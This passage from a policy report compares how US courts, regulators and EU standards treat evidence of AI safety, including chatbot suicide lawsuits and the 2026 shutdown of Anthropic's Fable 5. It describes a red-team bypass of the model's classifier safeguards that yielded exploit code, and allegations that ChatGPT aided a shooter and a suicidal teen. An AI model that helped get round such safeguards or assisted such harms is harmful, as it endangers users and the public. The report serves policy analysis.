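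A motion to dismiss makes a company take a position without producing new test results, and that position may raise a factual question the company would rather avoid. A widow has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's monitoring records would bear directly on that claim, but the widow is unlikely to see them unless the court lets the suit proceed.

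### Discovery

In *discovery*, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a company that destroys evidence, for instance by telling the jury it may assume the missing files were unfavourable. Companies face no comparable penalty for leaving something out of a voluntary report.

The Raines need discovery to prove their most serious allegations. Relying on press reports, their lawyers say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch one day before a Google event, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. When the family first sued, the lawyers expected to prove that safety staff had objected to the release, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).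 Test logs and launch approvals could confirm or refute these allegations. They could also show which tests OpenAI planned and then dropped, which outsiders can rarely learn from a published report.

Discovery can make internal messages public, as it did in Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. The judge who sent the case to trial pointed to messages from 2017 involving Greg Brockman, one of the founders, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk then lost because he had sued too late, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Verdict a Diversion From Coming Wave of AI Litigation, Lawyer Says*.

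Much of what a company hands over in discovery never reaches the public. Judges routinely issue protective orders that keep trade secrets and personal data confidential, and the lawyers who read the files are not allowed to discuss them. Discovery can still be valuable because it gives an opponent access to the files, even when regulators and rival laboratories learn nothing.

### Experts and the *Daubert* test

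Jurors cannot judge an AI evaluation without help, so each side hires experts. In federal courts, the judge first screens these witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The judge considers whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how high its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A December 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

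*Daubert* would have governed expert evidence in Garcia's case. The Raines' case is in California state court, where judges instead follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 state decision under which they exclude speculative opinions without going through the *Daubert* list.

An expert who wants to testify that GPT-4o's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows could make the same dangerous request after one message, after fifty and after five hundred, repeat this with many kinds of user, and count the failures. This method is testable and has a measurable error rate. The expert would also need the version of the model that Adam used, which OpenAI controls, so the experiment may depend on a discovery order. Edelson, the Raines' law firm, says it has in-house technologists who test AI systems, but a judge would still want to know how they chose their prompts.

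It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. If heavy users die by suicide at *r* times the rate of otherwise similar people, and the chatbot causes the difference, then it accounts for (*r* − 1) ÷ *r* of heavy users' suicides. That share is a third when *r* is 1.5 and exceeds half only when *r* is above 2. Many American courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as a benchmark when plaintiffs use population studies to show that something "more likely than not" caused an illness. This calculation could overstate a chatbot's effect, because people who are already in distress may use chatbots more. Chat logs partly make up for this weakness because they show what the system told a particular person in his last hours, a kind of record that victims of toxic chemicals don't have.

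Under this screening, a strict judge could exclude the best available evidence along with the weak, because methods for testing frontier models are often only months old and few have a known error rate or an agreed standard. A company's own safety report doesn't go through this screening, which is one reason to read its percentages with care.

### Settlement or verdict

Garcia's case never reached trial. MLex reported that Conway had left it to Character.AI to prove, through evidence-gathering, that a chatbot's words are protected speech. But in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms. The main public product of the case is an order on a motion to dismiss, which does not bind other judges. The sources for Garcia's (2025) Senate testimony included podcast interviews with one of Character.AI's founders and the court filings, which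 suggests that the public case still relied heavily on material anyone could find.

The Raines' case is still going. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated it with eleven others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers until August. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

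Social media companies have already faced juries on a similar theory. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. The verdict shows that jurors will hold a company responsible for how it designs software, but it settles little about chatbots, where the harmful words come from the company's own system rather than from other users.

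### Investigators who do not need a victim

State attorneys general can sue over misleading claims without proving that a chatbot killed anyone. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, brought separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents.

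The central question in these suits is whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it knew, so internal test results matter even if no injury resulted. Nine courts will consider much the same allegations, but these do not amount to nine independent investigations, because the eight October suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel evidence before it sues. The agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe it began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and said that people at other AI companies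 had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Its long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised a model as safe for children without adequate tests could therefore break the law even if the model later turned out to be safe. In practice, much of the burden is on the company to show what evidence it had and when. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

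### Published promises the law can enforce

Two states have gone further and made companies' own safety frameworks legally binding. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December and the legislature amended in 2026, now largely follows California's model.

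| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same group |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
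| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent example had promised in its framework to release no model until hired attackers had failed for a hundred hours. If it released the model after they had succeeded in sixty, California could seek a penalty for breaking the promise without having to prove that sixty hours was too short. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people able to compare the framework with what the company does.

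Neither state sets a minimum number of hours of testing. A company that promises only to "conduct appropriate red-teaming" gives the attorney general far less to enforce than one that commits to a specific threshold, so companies could have an incentive to be vague. A developer may also fall outside the laws if it trains a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below the computing threshold. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The laws may have a larger effect in other lawsuits, where a plaintiff could cite a company's own framework as evidence of what it considered safe practice.

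Much of this evidence stays out of public view. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

### When the government invokes national security

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear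 its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two courts considered different evidence. Under the law behind the second designation, a challenge goes straight to the appeals court in Washington, which reviews a record the government compiled. The government may show the judges classified material that the company never sees. There is no jury, and the company cannot search the Pentagon's files or cross-examine its experts as it could in an ordinary suit. In California, the constitutional claim made the government's motives part of the case.

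The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers often cite their continuing control over a model, such as the power to update filters or cut off abusive users, as a safeguard against misuse, but the Pentagon treated the same control as the hazard. The judges could accept this without a test of how likely Anthropic was to interfere with a military system or how much harm it could do.

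### The case against litigation

Critics of relying on lawsuits point out that a private plaintiff normally needs an injury to sue. That requirement works badly for the worst harms people fear from frontier models, since a suit over an engineered pandemic would come too late and no company could pay the damages. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to stop such a disaster in advance. Attorneys general and the FTC can act earlier, as defenders reply, but mostly against false statements and broken promises. They would find it much harder to act against a company that openly described a serious risk and released the model anyway.

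Lawsuits are also slow. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and twenty months later the court had not decided whether ChatGPT is a product. Developers replace their models several times in that period. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the suit still had effects long before any verdict, including a Senate hearing at which Adam's father testified. The group supplied technical expertise to the family, so it is not neutral, but the hearing took place within weeks of the filing. OpenAI also announced parental controls after the family sued, though the Raines' lawyers dismiss these as cosmetic, and the timing alone cannot prove that the suit caused them.

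Settlement is the more damaging objection to using lawsuits to learn whether AI systems are safe. A company has the most reason to settle when its internal documents look worst, so the evidence that reaches a public trial will tend to understate the problem. Defenders can answer that complaints and rulings remain public and that later plaintiffs learn which documents to ask for, but this helps lawyers more than researchers who want the test data. Judges could do more by refusing to seal evidence of continuing danger, though families who need money or privacy may have good reasons to accept confidential terms.

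Lawsuits may make companies less candid. The eight attorneys general used OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence against the company. Other developers could decide to write less down. Mandatory incident reporting reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because someone inside the company still has to decide that an event was serious enough to report.

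### How American is this?

The chatbot suits look much as the theory of an American style predicts. Opposing lawyers attack a published number, each side assumes the other is selecting its evidence, and a judge screens the experts by their methods more than by their public standing. The states' suits are also some evidence against industrial interest as an explanation, since they target OpenAI, one of the country's leading AI companies. But OpenAI is based in California, so the nine states that sued it have less to lose. SB 53 is stronger evidence against that explanation, because California imposed it on developers based there.

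Other parts fit the usual contrast with Europe badly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on documents that companies write about themselves, a form of proof usually associated with Europe. Jasanoff's scheme labels the American style transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the confidential settlement in Garcia's case and harder still with the classified record in the Pentagon case. Kagan's institutional explanation fits these cases better. Evidence is challenged where somebody has a right to sue and can demand the files. Anthropic had both in California, but in Washington the law let the government withhold from the company part of the evidence against it.

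## What evidence moves the US government to block or clear a model?

No federal law requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. But in June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their launch, then let them return less than three weeks later. It published no test results to justify either decision. The accounts of what happened come from Anthropic, a few official letters and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They are better evidence of what officials said had persuaded them than of what the models could do.

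### From voluntary tests to an executive order

Federal testing began under President Joe Biden, when leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

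CAISI had skilled staff but little power. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at AI companies was legally required to listen to it. It had about $15 million for 2026, while Britain's AISI had almost six times as much. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section describing the agreements from its website without explanation.

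By then Anthropic had alarmed Washington. In April it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from wide release. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models sets out a process with four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret standard tests, of how well AI models can hack.
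2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

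Under a further clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under another, which is standard in executive orders, the order gives no one rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

The secret tests cover only hacking, so the imagined model that helped a chemist towards a nerve agent might never become a covered frontier model if it were a poor hacker. The tests measure what a model can do, which matters for an inability claim, but the order sets no standard for how well safeguards must hold once a model has a dangerous capability. Within ten days the government had to decide that question. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

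The order does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consulting role. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the White House to allow as much publication as possible.

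### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

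Anthropic had the sort of evidence that American agencies are supposed to like. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method of bypassing safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower bypasses would probably turn up, because no developer could yet prevent all of them.

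On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies had called officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The news report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the NSA had reviewed the problem and believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails.

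A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called on Friday afternoon and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could access either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

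Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic says he gave no specific details, and that before the shutdown it had received only "verbal evidence" of a bypass. Export law specialists doubted that he had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and developers generally do not export them.

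### What did the bypass prove?

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added very little danger, because a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere.

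Administration officials gave a much more alarming version in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), in which the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The two versions cannot both be true, and comparing Mythos 5 with weaker models is a good way to choose between them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

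Officials still had some reason to worry. Amazon found its bypass within days of the launch, even though testers had already spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, so that testing may have been weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic hoped. A narrow bypass also can't show how far a foreign intelligence service would get with more time. But that argument applies to every frontier model with safeguards, and Anthropic said that holding everybody to the same standard would essentially stop new releases.

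The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved:

| Point in dispute | Anthropic or people close to it | Officials or people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | The government explicitly approved Fable 5's release | Anthropic failed to respect the June order |
| Request to fix the problem | The first call gave no details, and the company never refused | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model |
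| Attitude | Senior staff engaged from the beginning | The company was reckless and brushed off the warning |

Another person close to Anthropic made a weaker claim than explicit approval, telling Axios that the government had received notice several times and did not object. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Amodei of refusing (Fortune, 2026). A Politico report, summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quoted a senior White House official who called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Politico also reported that officials regarded Amazon's findings as proof.

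Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another possible explanation for the controls, fear of China, which has little to do with the bypass. Axios reported that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat, and a spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5. If fear of China was the real reason, Amazon's report may have been more an opportunity to impose the controls than evidence for them.

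On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and asked which bodies had prepared them and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, which he said the law did not require. Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its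 evaluations had little influence on the decision. If both accounts are accurate, the government had a technical assessment but decided mostly on other grounds.

### What changed by 30 June

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, from 26 June, in which Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. He did not explain how Anthropic had resolved the original concern. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

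The evidence about the safeguards had changed in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. That is a good result against a known technique, but much weaker evidence that the classifier would stop a new one. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its findings, so the public learned of this assessment only from Anthropic, whose product was being assessed. If CAISI thought the earlier safeguards were that strong, the new classifier cannot be the whole reason the government changed its mind.

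Lutnick's public explanations were brief. His statement in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* again referred to an evaluation of diversion risks. He also wrote, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune, that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but "alignment" can mean almost anything.

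Lutnick's letter gave more attention to promises. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, says Anthropic made the promises in exchange for its freedom to export. In its own announcement, Anthropic listed earlier government access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. These commitments may well make later models safer, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe on 30 June.

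Nobody had agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a severity scale. Anthropic's proposal scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability. Such a scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about, although the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in low scores.

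### OpenAI's staged release

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American developer before a release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

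OpenAI's case combined evidence of the model's limits with evidence about its safeguards. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the most powerful version had found flaws in two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox, but had not built a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards. The company acknowledged that benchmarks could not cover every way people might use the model. It also objected to this kind of government access process becoming the long-term default.

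CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

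The official was right about the text of the June order, but in practice a company had just watched the government shut down a competitor's product. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the process is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the officials' own remarks support this conclusion.

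### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The order's voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The White House finished it that month but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). On 9 September, 28 organisations protested in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards and how the process worked. They also feared that smaller developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies could read the rules.

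On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", which is why CAISI became CAISSI. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

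On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

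External auditors could supply the independent evidence that was missing in June. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditors will start work before the January standards exist. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can more easily confirm that a company follows its own procedures than judge whether those procedures are good enough.

The government's own testers were also becoming less separate from the White House. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, NDTV reported. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, according to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),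 an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute the findings. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice a change in the findings without published reports.

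### How much secrecy do the tests need?

Classified tests have some advantages. If a benchmark's questions leak, a developer can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. A hacking test may also contain working attacks on software that people still use, so publishing it would help criminals. There is also some reason to keep the exact threshold secret, since a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it.

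These reasons do not apply to the rest of the process. The government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what safeguards a developer must demonstrate and how it can contest a result, without revealing any test questions. It could also publish a short verdict on each model. As the Associated Press pointed out, American car regulators publish their crash-test results. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can use those results to attack a car. But CAISI published assessments of AI models, including Chinese ones, until June, so some openness is evidently workable.

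The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

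This would address most of the worry about leaks, but less of the worry about political pressure, because many of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be better at finding a faulty test than at resisting a determined superior. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating the details of every frontier model in federal systems makes those systems a target for spies. Each additional assessor gives spies another place to attack.

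### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give federal testing a basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into statute and raise its authorised funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. It would also make frontier developers use a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

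Three later proposals go further, and none had become law by 4 December. As a December article in Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, explains, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
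| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some harms their models cause to others |

Schiff's bill would change the burden of proof most clearly. Under the June order, a developer may release a model unless officials find both a reason and a legal power to stop it. If the law required approval, a developer with weak evidence would have to wait. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a rule would have required Lutnick to disclose his evidence in June, or at least show it to a judge.

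### Has Washington abandoned the American style?

The Fable 5 case does not fit well with the open, numerical style that Jasanoff attributes to the United States. Anthropic had numbers, but officials seem to have given more weight to a demonstration by a company they trusted and to whether Anthropic took them seriously. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". This reliance on trust is closer to Jasanoff's account of Britain. However, anonymous accounts of a few weeks in June cannot show that Washington has changed its habits.

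People contested the decision in open letters, posts on X and a congressional hearing, but they had no venue of the kind Longino asks for, where both sides had to answer each other with the same evidence in front of them. This is partly because the 2018 statute behind Lutnick's letter exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. Kagan's theory predicts less open argument under those conditions, so the case supports his institutional explanation over a purely cultural one.

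Fear of a security threat best explains the secrecy. Trump ordered classified tests of hacking within two months of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and Lutnick cited the danger of foreign spies to justify his letter. Limited capacity may also have mattered. Transformer found that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The US government may therefore have relied on Amazon because CAISI, its own testing centre, had less to offer, although the NSA has plenty of experts. Industrial interest is the weakest explanation, at least in its simple form, because the government withdrew a leading American product while Chinese models with weaker guardrails stayed available. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how officials would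 treat equally dangerous models from China.

Secrecy is an American tradition too, as a defender of national styles could point out. In the 1990s, the government restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. But a theory that gives the United States both an open style and a secret one has to predict which will apply, as the security explanation already does. Federal reviews of a harm with no military use, such as a chatbot's effect on suicidal teenagers, would better test the two explanations. If officials kept that evidence secret too, fear of foreign attack could not be the reason.

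## Why does EU law accept technical standards as evidence of safety?

In June 2026 officials in Washington were deciding whether to take a model offline while still deciding how strong its safeguards had to be. EU law is meant to settle such questions in advance. The AI Act states in general terms what risky AI systems must achieve, and committees of experts outside government write the detailed technical standards. A company that follows these standards has evidence of compliance that authorities in all 27 member states must accept unless they find a fault. But by late October 2026, more than two years after the act came into force, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had this legal effect.

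### The method of 1985

European governments used to write the technical details of products into EU law, which often took years of negotiation. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach". The law would state only the results a product must achieve, called *essential requirements*, and private standards bodies would work out how to achieve them. The EU has since regulated toys, machinery, lifts and much else this way.

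A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a cybersecurity standard, for example, creates no presumption that a product meets the rules on biased data.

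Companies can ignore the standards and show in some other way that they meet the law, but then they have to justify their own methods. The presumption shifts part of the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show what is wrong with a product built to the standard if they doubt it.

### A CV-screening tool under the AI Act

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Point 4 of the act's Annex III lists such tools as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses, but never software that profiles people, as this tool does. The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 and 17. The standards in the table come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. A standard marked "pr" is a draft.

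| Article | What the company must do | Standard meant to supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable harms to applicants, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | prEN 18228 |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check it for bias | prEN 18283 (bias), prEN 18284 (datasets) |
| 11 and 12, documentation and logs | Write a technical file, and build the software to record its own operation | prEN 18229-1 (logs) |
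| 13, transparency | Give employers instructions that include the tool's limits | prEN 18229-2 |
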